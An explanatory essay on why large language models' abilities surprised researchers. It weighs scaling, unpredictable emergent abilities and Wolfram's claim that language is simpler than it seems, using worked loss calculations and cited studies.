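# Why the Abilities of Large Language Models Surprised Researchers: Gaps in Understanding or the Structure of Language

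## What was expected of language models, and the question their success raises

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text before it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies make these programs by running enormous amounts of writing, much of it from the web, through a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) and adjusting the numbers until the network predicts the writing well. Despite this narrow goal, the programs learned to translate, answer questions, write software and solve word problems better than most specialists in language technology had thought likely. Researchers still disagree about why the specialists were wrong. Some point to how little anyone knew about training at very large scale, while others suspect that language is more orderly, and therefore easier to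 learn, than people had realised.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In *Large Language Models*, a set of lectures for mathematicians and physicists, Douglas (2023) gives the example of "supersymmetrization", which splits into "super", "symmetry" and "ization", pieces that appear in many other words.

Take the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove" and suppose, to keep things simple, that each word is one token. After "She put the kettle on the", a model might give a probability of 0.6 to "stove", 0.2 to "table" and 0.05 to "shelf", and spread the remaining 0.15 over every other token in its vocabulary. (These numbers are invented.) The next token is in fact "stove". The loss on that token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it: −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. If the sentence had ended with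 "table", the loss would have been −ln 0.2, about 1.61, and with "shelf" it would have been about 3.00. Over a text of N predicted tokens, the loss is the average:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)

A lower score is better, but a model can't reach zero on ordinary text because people have choices when they write. For instance, the kettle could have gone on the table.

The same probabilities let the model write. A program picks a token according to them, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps as many times as needed.

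Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next. The program then changes the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) so that this token would get slightly more probability in similar contexts. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, notes that a model fresh from pretraining tends to continue an instruction instead of following it, so a request for a recipe may produce more requests for recipes. Developers therefore add post-training, which is further training on instructions, human ratings of answers, or tasks whose answers a computer can check.

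A benchmark is a standard set of test items that researchers use to compare systems. In-context learning occurs when a model does a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, the text a user supplies, with no change to the model's parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, distinguish "zero-shot" tests, where the prompt contains only an instruction, from "few-shot" tests, where it also contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100.

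In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, written before the large models existed, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued that a predictor of text should learn more than plausible wording. People often demonstrate tasks in writing without meaning to. One web page in the training data quotes a French patent notice, adds "translated to English", and gives the English. A model that predicts those last words well has, in effect, translated the notice. If a text contains a task and its answer, predicting the answer is part of predicting the text, so in principle a perfect predictor would also be perfect at the task. But nobody knew how close real training could get to perfect prediction, and in the researchers' early experiments on a simplified version of the problem, learning was much slower than with direct instruction.

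### What researchers assumed before 2018

For most of the history of artificial intelligence, the natural way to build a language system was to write down what it needed to know. For grammar, Douglas explains, designers encode the rules of a language in a formal framework, and a program reports whether those rules allow a given string of words and what structure they give it. Cyc, an early and well-known project, took the same approach to common sense and holds over 25 million hand-entered assertions about the everyday world. People recognised long ago that rules true in every case are very rare outside closed worlds such as chess, and that covering everything else takes a huge number of rules.

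Statistical prediction of text was already an established alternative by the late 1980s, but it had an obvious limit. The simplest models count how often each word follows the few words before it, which works tolerably for strings of three or four words but fails for longer ones. Douglas estimates that the whole internet contains roughly a trillion words, and even that includes only a tiny fraction of the twenty-word strings a person might plausibly write. A model that can only handle strings it has already seen therefore cannot handle a paragraph. Neural networks offered a way around this because they can treat similar strings similarly, but before 2012 many people believed that networks with so many parameters would fit their training examples and fail on anything new.

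Researchers also usually trained a separate system for each task. Radford and colleagues described the dominant approach as collecting examples of correct behaviour, training a system to imitate them, and testing it on more of the same. This produced "narrow experts". The most ambitious attempts to train one system on many language tasks had used 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and objective. If each pair is counted as one training example, that was far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that systems then needed to generalise well, so a general system seemed very far away.

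Researchers differed in which of these views they held. Neural networks had already changed language technology by 2017, according to Quanta Magazine's 2025 oral history, which drew on interviews with 19 researchers. But the older outlook persisted. Bowman cites a 2022 survey in which 51% of language-technology researchers agreed that strong built-in biases designed by experts, such as a universal grammar, would be necessary for some important practical problems. That claim covers only some problems, so it is much weaker than saying that nothing useful could work without such biases.

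### From BERT to GPT-4

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network that relates the words of a passage to one another. Within about a year, OpenAI's GPT, with 117 million parameters, and Google's BERT, released in October 2018, had used it to influential effect. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained their model on unlabelled text, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled examples of one task) with a single extra output layer, and set new records on eleven language tasks. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a direct scale-up of GPT that began to translate, summarise and answer questions without task-specific training, though far less well than the best specialised systems. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could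 pick up many tasks from a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and Bowman reports that GPT-4 outperformed qualified people on many graduate and professional exams. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist academic questions, according to Anthropic's own figures, reported in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

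Bowman writes that the early models in this sequence, GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, hardly differ in design. This is odd given how much their abilities differ. GPT could label text but could not generally write coherently, while GPT-3 was useful across a wide range of tasks. GPT-3 used roughly 20,000 times more computation than GPT, along with more data and more parameters. Developing the models took plenty of invention, but nearly all of it went into making very large computing jobs run.

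### Four things called surprise

People who say that language models surprised them can mean quite different things, and confusing these meanings leads to faulty arguments about the surprise.

When researchers call an ability surprising, they sometimes mean that everyone expected it but it came early. In a forecasting contest Bowman mentions, for example, one year of progress exceeded what forecasters had expected after three.

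Researchers were sometimes surprised by an ability that nobody had trained for. The clearest example is GPT-2's French. Radford and colleagues had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data, and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text, some 500 times less than earlier work on learning translation without paired examples had used. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 when translating from French into English on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. That was far below the 33.5 of the best system that learned without paired examples, and from English into French GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing words one by one from a dictionary. The translations were poor, but the team was surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all.

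GPT-3's arithmetic is similar. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems in their test and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They searched for only two ways of writing each problem, but the model's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a 1, also look more like errors in calculation than in recall.

It is unclear how much of a surprise in-context learning was. Bowman says that GPT-3's ability to do it on practical tasks appears to have been discovered only after training. But Brown and colleagues present GPT-3 as a test of the hypothesis that this ability would grow with scale. Their paper was written after the experiment, so it cannot prove what they expected beforehand. Still, Radford and colleagues had put example translations into GPT-2's prompt a year earlier, so what was new in 2020 was mostly how well the technique worked.

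A third meaning is that the method was too simple. Ray Mooney, who directs the artificial intelligence laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quanta Magazine that he still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for language, but he had not realised that a wrong model could do amazing things with enough data. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalled a talk at which one of the transformer's inventors almost made a joke of how little linguistics had gone into it, and the main reaction was that it was all hacks.

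Some people who call these abilities surprising mean that performance jumped with size. Brown and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions right about half the time, while one with 175 billion got all of them right. On three-digit addition, the smaller model scored below 10% and the larger 80.2%. These results would startle someone who had seen only the smaller model, but they were exceptions. The same paper reports fairly smooth improvement on most tasks, and no model of any size succeeded at reversing the letters of a word.

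A person can be surprised in one of these ways and not in another. Radford and colleagues predicted that a large enough model would begin to learn tasks from plain text, and built GPT-2 to test this, but its French still surprised them. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania told Quanta Magazine that he had not predicted ChatGPT but was prepared for it, because GPT-3 had already given him what he called a career-existential crisis. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, sees no change in principle, since researchers have hoped to learn something general from large amounts of text since at least 2013. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI's team used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's final loss and its pass rate on part of a programming benchmark before training had finished. Those two results therefore hardly surprised the team, but it does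 not follow that they could have listed what else the model would do.

### Language, learning systems or scale

The two explanations at issue can both be true. The first is that researchers did not understand what training at scale would produce. The second is that language has more regularity than they had assumed, a conclusion the physicist Stephen Wolfram drew from ChatGPT. If language has an order that nobody had described, then researchers did not know about that order, and their expectations failed through ignorance either way. Saying that they "did not understand" therefore settles very little unless we also say what they did not understand.

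The knowledge researchers lacked may have been about language. That would be true if a linguist in 2018 who knew exactly how much grammar and knowledge of the world ordinary text reflects would have foreseen GPT-3 from that alone.

It could have been learning systems. Perhaps everyone had a fair idea of what text contains, and the mistake was about what a large network can extract from it. The old worry about too many parameters was a mistake of this kind, and it had nothing special to do with language: networks of the same family overtook other methods in computer vision in 2012. So was the missing link between loss and ability. Douglas remarks that there was no strong reason to think a lower loss would bring new kinds of ability. (Opinion has moved a long way since. In November 2026, according to El Badil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic news report, OpenAI's chief scientist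 proposed loss as a shared measure for pacing safety work across companies.)

The surprise could also have been about how far anyone would push scale, which depended on companies and their budgets. By estimates that Douglas cites, it took tens of millions of dollars to train one of the largest GPT-3 models once. Someone who already believed that bigger models would keep improving might have needed only that figure to get the forecast right, but most people did not believe this. Bowman recalled in Quanta Magazine that the background assumption after BERT was that transformers would not get much better without new breakthroughs. Someone who assumed this would have expected the extra spending to bring little improvement.

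These kinds of ignorance are hard to separate because a regularity in text helps only a learner that can find it. Word-counting models were trained on the same language and came nowhere near producing a coherent page. Still, particular abilities can suggest one kind of ignorance more than another. People already knew the rules of addition, so when GPT-3 learned to add two-digit numbers, the surprise was about the learner or its size rather than about arithmetic. GPT-2's French is harder to classify. Ten megabytes of French may have been enough because French and English share more structure than the team had expected, or because a network that has learned English well needs very little data to learn a second language. The translation score alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

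## Did researchers misjudge training, or overlook scale?

Before a company trains a large language model, it can estimate fairly accurately how low the model's loss will be, but it has no comparable way to predict what the model will be able to do. Some researchers think this explains the surprise, because nobody understood training well enough to say which abilities it would produce. Others think the results were foreseeable. They argue that by 2020 the falling loss gave researchers good reason to expect much more capable models, but that most did not take it seriously.

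### A loss target without a list of abilities

Developers forecast loss with scaling laws, formulas that relate it to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation used. They fit such a formula to small models and extend it to the large one they want to build. According to Bowman, the small models behind OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 took about 0.1% of the resources the final model needed. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares parameters, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. If developers increase all of them together, the loss keeps falling, but a shortage of one limits the gain. A lower loss also tends to go with better average performance across many tasks, so a company can treat a bigger model as a fairly safe investment.

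Loss averaged over all text can fall smoothly as models grow while performance on a single task changes quickly, because any one task is a tiny slice of what a model might write. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. One of their examples is DeepMind's language model Gopher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are, but someone who had seen only the smaller versions could reasonably have concluded that the method didn't work on exam questions.

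If anything, the weather comparison overstates how well researchers can forecast language models. Meteorologists have equations for the atmosphere, and much of their difficulty comes from small measurement errors that grow. No one has equations that predict a model's abilities from its loss. Ganguli and colleagues write of the abrupt changes that "it is not clear when or why this happens".

Testing the finished model is of limited help, because people can only test for abilities they have thought of. To illustrate this, the same team gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would commit another crime. Nobody had built the models for this, and the team does not think anyone should use them for it. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%. COMPAS, an algorithm made to score this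 risk, reached 66%, and neither system is accurate enough to trust. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The team thinks the model probably picked up the bias from both pretraining and the few example cases in the prompt. Its developers could not have foreseen either the ability or the bias from the loss.

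Bowman argues that models predictably become more capable as developers spend more, even without new design ideas, but that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably from the same spending. He describes a laboratory that trains a larger model than anyone before it as "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting something valuable but can predict little about what it will be.

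His best example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model does better on a hard problem by writing out its working. Researchers did not discover that GPT-3 could do this until several months after OpenAI had made the model widely available. Gopher illustrates a different kind of ignorance. Its smaller versions could not pass the exam, so a forecaster would have needed a theory of what happens at larger sizes. People were already using GPT-3 every day, and to find this ability they needed a better prompt, which a theory of scale would not have given them.

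Some researchers who believe in scale also say that particular abilities are unpredictable. *Predictability and Surprise* lists among its authors Jared Kaplan, who led influential work on scaling laws, Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. They had correctly expected larger models to succeed, but they still wrote that they could not predict what a larger model would do.

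### What Yudkowsky had not expected

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned about the dangers of AI, is one of the few prominent figures to have publicly reviewed his own expectations. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (6 April 2023), Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether language models could lead to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do). Yudkowsky said he had thought that "stack more layers", meaning making the same kind of network bigger, would not get there, but GPT-4 had gone further than he expected that method to go. He added that he could not be sure OpenAI had only made the network bigger, since the company had not said how it built GPT-4.

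He also tried to work out where his thinking had gone wrong. He had found it much easier to picture the end of the process, when a system has every ability, than a stage at which it has only some. Abilities have to arrive in some order, so he could have foreseen such a stage, even if he could not have said what it would look like. GPT-4 was staying in this odd, nearly human stage longer than he had imagined. Yet when Patel asked how much this had changed his model of intelligence, he answered, "Very little."

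In a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in late 2021, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 some evidence for "the Dario viewpoint", named after Amodei, because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction about it". Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could not think of any, and said that his theory was not supposed to produce them except in rare cases.

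Yudkowsky's account only partly supports the claim that nobody could have predicted the abilities of large language models. He could not foresee the order in which abilities would arrive, but he also underrated a method that, as he acknowledged, someone else had rated more highly. Ngo recalled that Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, was also optimistic about language in the summer of 2018. But Ngo did not know how far OpenAI's internal work on GPT-2 had gone by then, so Christiano may already have seen promising results.

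### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the case for scale in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by GPT-3. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

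His argument starts from the observation that people rely on logic, cause and effect, history and the behaviour of physical objects whenever they write, usually without spelling any of it out. A model learning to predict their writing can begin with cruder patterns, but these eventually stop improving its predictions. The table summarises his account of training and gives the loss in bits per character. Loss is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. He based the figures loosely on his experience with small networks and offers them only as illustrations.

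| What the model has learned | Approximate loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so every character code is equally likely | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur | 5 |
| Which words exist, and how plurals and punctuation work | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear near one another | just under 3 |
| Some word order and grammar | 2 |
| Consistent pronouns and imitation of genres | 1 to 2 |

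The early gains are large and quick. A model removes three of the eight bits just by learning that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears about every five characters. Later it learns that "Washington" often appears near "Jefferson", and later still that "Jefferson was President after" makes "Washington" likely as the next word. Around this point, models that only count short strings of words fall behind, because they cannot track things like an open bracket.

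After that, each improvement is harder to achieve and looks smaller. Branwen gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she", or "he", likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but a model that always gets it right gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Other mistakes, such as ice cream that melts in a freezer or a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, are rarer and so affect the average even less. By this stage the model has learned spelling and most grammar, so it can lower its loss further only by getting such cases right. Branwen estimates that people score about 0.7 bits per character and argues that the gap between a good model and a person consists of everything the model still fails to understand.

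Branwen thinks a large network will memorise its training text while that is the easiest way to predict it, and uses addition to explain why it eventually isn't. A network can probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so at first storing them works better. But the web contains far more sums than the network has room for. After enough examples, the general method predicts more of them and takes up less space, so training favours it.

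Branwen did not find the argument convincing until the GPT-3 experiment changed his mind, and he gives good reasons for his earlier doubts. Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists. A network might have kept absorbing facts without learning anything deeper, or it might have needed a completely different design.

Sutton (2019) drew a similar conclusion from 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. The chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, speech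 sounds and the human vocal tract. Each time, the hand-built knowledge helped at first but held progress back as computing power became cheaper.

Sutton published this in March 2019, a month after OpenAI released GPT-2. A researcher who accepted his argument had reason to favor larger language models over cleverer linguistic rules, but Sutton did not predict translation, programming or any other language ability, or estimate how large a model would have to be. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the idea that language turned out to be simple. He thought the contents of minds were "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wanted learning methods that could capture this complexity because people could not write it down.

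Some people saw the same pattern in language technology as it happened. Bowman helped run a public leaderboard for language benchmarks and often checked new entries. He told Quanta Magazine that the winning results were, increasingly, "old or simple ideas scaled up". Most of his colleagues could see the same evidence that scale was working, and many of them took it as a fact about benchmarks. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, recalled that things had become "a scaling game" that he didn't find interesting in itself.

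### A large ability in a small change of loss

A calculation helps explain how scale could matter so much and why so few people noticed. Suppose one word in every 1,000 depends on reasoning, such as the answer at the end of a worked problem. A small model gives the right word a probability of 0.1, and a larger model gives it 0.9. The two models predict the other 999 words equally well.

Loss on the reasoning word, small model: −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits

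Loss on the reasoning word, larger model: −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits

Fall in average loss: (3.32 − 0.15) / 1,000 ≈ 0.003 bits per word

The larger model has gone from usually missing the answer to usually getting it, but the average loss has hardly changed. Someone watching only the loss might well have decided that further training was not worth the money.

The same calculation also supports the claim that abilities were unpredictable. A different model could reason no better than the small one but give every correct word a probability about 0.2% higher, so that 0.500 becomes 0.501. Its average loss would fall by the same 0.003 bits. A developer could therefore forecast the loss perfectly and still not know which of the two models training would produce.

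The arithmetic also doesn't show how soon the ability will arrive. If the reasoning word came up once in a million words, the saving would be 0.000003 bits per word, and training would favour a model that gets it right far more weakly. The scaling hypothesis holds only if the valuable patterns are common enough, and easy enough to learn, for a model of realistic size to pick them up, and that depends partly on language itself.

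### What the believers in scale had predicted

In 2020, Branwen wrote that it was shocking how "unsurprising and easily predicted" the progress had been for anyone who listened to the right people. One of those people was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast in 1998 that computing power to rival a human brain would become affordable in the 2020s, with machines in the range of lizards and mice a decade earlier. His forecast has held up well as a guide to timing, but it concerned the price of computers, and nobody could have worked out from it that a text predictor would learn to translate French.

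In the same essay, Branwen asks whether anyone had predicted, with numbers, that these results would come when they did, and answers, "Not that I know of." He adds in a note that no one is on record as successfully predicting the specific abilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3. By December 2020, he says, almost no researcher was willing to go on record about what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do.

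GPT-3 surprised him as well. The results of several earlier large models had suggested to him that the gains from size were beginning to shrink, and he thought it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 went well beyond that, and its loss was still falling along the line that OpenAI's researchers had drawn from smaller models. He also wrote that nothing in the standard benchmark results would have led him to expect the jokes and inventive prose he got from the model.

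OpenAI's researchers, who believed in scale, correctly predicted that loss would keep falling and that larger models would get better at picking up tasks from text. At the time, many of their colleagues thought progress would stall soon after BERT. But these predictions were about general improvement, and I know of none that listed particular abilities.

Overlooking scale can explain why so many people were astonished at how good GPT-3 was overall, but not why chain-of-thought reasoning went unnoticed for months, since the people who had expected scale to bring large gains missed it too.

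Branwen, judging from outside, thought other companies had held back from building something like GPT-3 because they did not believe that size alone would achieve much. Google and DeepMind had the computers, money and staff to do it. Later events fit his account. Five months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, nobody had published a comparable model larger than 17 billion parameters. About a year after the announcement, as Ganguli and colleagues show, models of similar size began to appear in quick succession from companies in Israel, China, South Korea and elsewhere. Those companies apparently went ahead because they had seen that scale worked, without waiting for a theory of why it did.

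### Whether larger models did anything new

One critic accepted that loss would keep falling and doubted that this would matter much. The blogger nostalgebraist, signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' argument into four claims:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss with more data and computation.
2. The loss might fall all the way to the true randomness of text.
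3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

He agreed with the first three and rejected the last. He thought most of the great advance had already happened in the smallest new models, such as the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Larger versions mostly "de-noised" what the small ones could do, so abilities that had worked occasionally began to work more often.

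His main evidence was a comparison in the GPT-3 paper. On most tasks where the researchers tested both models, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT that was 500 times smaller. If such a small model could do these tasks after a little training, they did not require GPT-3's size. He blamed the confusion on prompting. A model that continues text has to infer what the prompt's author wants before it can show any skill, and larger models are better at this. A larger model may therefore score higher because it interprets the request correctly, even if smaller models could also do the task. Experiments by another blogger, janus, supported this explanation. When GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often repeated the French or produced a blank line instead of attempting a translation.

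He also expected gradual change because of the shape of the loss function. Raising the probability of a correct word from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by one bit, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by only 0.17 bits. The loss therefore falls most when a model improves where it is weakest, so a small model should become passable at nearly all tasks before it excels at one.

Parts of this have held up. GPT-2's poor but recognisable translations are what he would have expected from a smaller model. In notes added in November 2021, he also cited a study in which researchers tuned prompts by computer and got GPT models to match BERT models of similar size. Ordinary prompts had not brought out everything those models could do.

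His claim that abilities never switch on suddenly held up less well, as he soon acknowledged. He had already listed GPT-3's arithmetic as an exception. The same notes mention early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. Its organisers had presented four examples, and performance improved smoothly on two of them but jumped at around 100 billion parameters on the others.

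His forecast about reasoning has failed. He expected future models to remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and thought that "little will come of it". That is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's results on professional exams or later models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Those models had also been through post-training, so we can't tell from their scores how far larger pretraining alone would have taken them. Even so, he had predicted that the larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and few people would now call them banal.

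The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one is also weak. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish correctly about 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will do so about 82% of the time. Only reliability has improved, but a user would say that the second model can do the task and the first cannot.

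### Human-level prediction as a marker

If understanding depends on removing the last bits of loss, then human performance seems a natural endpoint. Branwen asked how anyone could deny that a model understood text if it predicted every string as well as a person could. He guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's. He then estimated, by what he called an irresponsible extrapolation, that closing the gap would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation.

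In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested people on the task language models are trained to do. They showed 60 participants the beginnings of random web documents and asked them to guess the next token, revealing the answer each time. Participants got 29% of 18,530 guesses right, while GPT-3 scored 49% on the same data. A model with 125 million parameters, about the size of the original GPT, beat every participant except one, who had made only 70 guesses. Practice didn't seem to help much, as the seven participants who guessed more than 500 tokens scored between 26% and 32%.

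A model's training loss depends on the probabilities it assigns, not just on whether it picks the most likely token. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the team ran a second experiment in which participants saw two candidate tokens and judged how much more likely one was than the other. From 1,640 judgements, the team estimated that people did worse than even a toy model with two layers. This result is much weaker evidence than the simpler guessing game, which already showed small models ahead of people. The method treats all participants as if they shared one set of probabilities, it allowed only 11 possible answers, and some players found the scoring hard to follow. The result also conflicts with the classic estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who put human performance at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, though he used a different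 text and perhaps more practised guessers.

Models therefore surpassed people at predicting text at about the size of the original GPT, which generally could not write a coherent page. The team's explanation is that a writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to weigh all the ways someone else might have continued it. Much of this involves guessing phrasing and word choice, which models do very well and people have little reason to practise.

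A model can predict text better than a person on average and still fail at the rare word that requires reasoning. Suppose that, in 1,000 words of text, a person gives that word a probability of 0.9 and a model gives it 0.1, while the model's probabilities for the correct word are 1% higher than the person's on the other 999. The model loses 0.003 bits per word by failing to reason and gains 0.014 through its better feel for phrasing, so its average loss is lower. Branwen could still be right that the hardest patterns in text demand understanding, but a model can beat people's average loss without having learned those patterns. He estimated that reaching people's average loss would take 2.2 million times more computation, but GPT-3 had probably already surpassed it.

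## The case that language is more regular than it looks

Some writers think large networks found so much in text because language is more orderly than anyone had noticed, so there was less to learn than people had supposed.

### Wolfram's argument from ChatGPT

The best-known version of this view is Stephen Wolfram's. In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Wolfram, in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, reasoned roughly as follows:

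1. Human language, with the thinking behind it, has always looked like a pinnacle of complexity. People could even wonder whether brains needed some undiscovered physics to produce it.
2. ChatGPT produces it with a network of finite size, built from very simple parts. Wolfram gives it 175 billion parameters. For each new token, the calculation passes once through about 400 layers and never loops back.
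3. The network can't do this by looking up text it has seen, because people have written only a tiny fraction of the possible passages.
4. Nobody gave the network a theory of language, and no known theory implied that the method would work.
5. Language must therefore be "somehow simpler than it seems", and during training the network found regularities that nobody had written down.

He calls these regularities laws of language, and also laws of thought, because people express their thoughts in language. Two kinds have long been familiar. Grammar limits which types of word can stand next to each other. Aristotle's logic describes patterns of argument that hold whatever their subject, such as "All X are Y. This is not Y, so it's not an X."

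Wolfram expects to find many more regularities in what he calls a semantic grammar, a set of rules about which concepts can sensibly go together. A semantic grammar would rule out "Inquisitive electrons eat blue theories for fish", which ordinary grammar allows. It would accept "The elephant traveled to the Moon", which is false but makes sense because elephants are objects and objects can travel. In a passage that the blog New Savanna (2024) quoted, he presents this hidden grammar as the scientific discovery that explains why ChatGPT works.

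The last step of the argument is weak. An unexpected success means that some expectation was wrong, but it doesn't show which. Wolfram's own essay describes how networks had already learned to recognise handwritten digits and to tell cats from dogs, also without any theory of how people do it. If a network's success shows that its subject is simpler than it seemed, then those images must be simpler than they seemed too. That may be true, but then the discovery isn't particularly about language, and it could just as well be about networks.

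Wolfram observes another difficulty. ChatGPT has nearly as many parameters as its training data had words, so it compresses the text rather little, which is odd if a few simple laws govern the text. He answers that the network's version of the laws is probably much longer than the shortest one. Many of the parameters may also store facts. No rule of English determines the population of Paris, so a model must store the number to predict text that mentions it. In a livestream in October 2025, Wolfram called it absurd to train a language model to store the third digit of that number. Language could therefore have simple rules even if no small model could predict the web well.

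Wolfram also looked for the laws. A network represents any piece of text as a list of numbers, which he treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. He plotted how this position moves over 40 steps as the model writes, hoping to find something like the laws of motion in physics, but conceded that the result looked like a mess. As he suggested, he may have been looking at the wrong variables, but the laws remain a conjecture.

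### An experiment with parentheses

To see how a network might pick up grammar, Wolfram trained small transformers on strings of opening and closing parentheses. In a correct string, every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. You can check this with a running total that starts at zero, goes up by one for each "(" and goes down by one for each ")". The total must never fall below zero, and it must end at zero. For "(()())" it runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0.

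A transformer with one attention block, the component that relates each token to earlier ones, learned very little about matching parentheses. A transformer with two blocks and some 400,000 parameters learned to handle short strings after about 10 million examples. But after one complete string, it still gave a 15% probability to another closing parenthesis, which could not be correct. When Wolfram gave it increasingly long runs of opening parentheses to complete, it succeeded up to a certain length and then began to fail.

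He concluded that such networks are good at what a person can do at a glance and unreliable at explicit procedures such as counting. They handle English better because nearby words give many hints about what can come next. He expected ChatGPT to manage Aristotle's syllogisms but fail at more sophisticated formal logic, and he recommended connecting it to computational tools, including those his company sells.

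The experiment counts against taking "simpler" to mean that English is learnable just because its rules are short. The rule for parentheses fits in a sentence or two, while linguists have never managed to write down all of English grammar, yet the network struggled with parentheses. Wolfram's remarks about hints and counting suggest a better claim, that ordinary text takes few steps of computation to produce and contains clues at every step. But that claim is as much about how networks compute as about language.

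Some of the limits he described have since loosened. He noted that ChatGPT's network could loop only by writing a token and then reading it back. Developers have made heavy use of this by training models to write out long working before they answer. A model that writes down the running total needs only the last total and the next symbol at each step, however long the string is. Many systems can also run code.

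In the 2025 livestream, Wolfram counted chain-of-thought reasoning among several merely incremental improvements. Later models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam make that look too dismissive, although the models achieved them using tools of the general kind he had recommended. He also described giving a model 100 sequences of whole numbers and asking for a formula for each. After long reasoning, it found formulas for about two of the sequences on which his other methods had failed. He suspected the formulas came from a published paper.

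### What Wolfram has said since

During the same livestream, Wolfram said ChatGPT had surprised everyone, but he neither repeated nor withdrew the claim that language is simple. He also thought he had good evidence that much of what happens inside a language model consists of "lumps of irreducible computation", which is hard to reconcile with that claim. In his usage, a computation is irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is to carry out every step. If models produce language this way, researchers are less likely to be able to extract simple laws from them, although language might still follow such laws.

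A few months earlier, Wolfram had written in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that language of the kind people use is possible with the 100 billion neurons of a human brain, but apparently not with the 100 million or so of a cat's. Language could have simple laws and still need a large brain or network to master them. No title on Wolfram's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which lists his essays on the subject up to September 2026, suggests a retraction.

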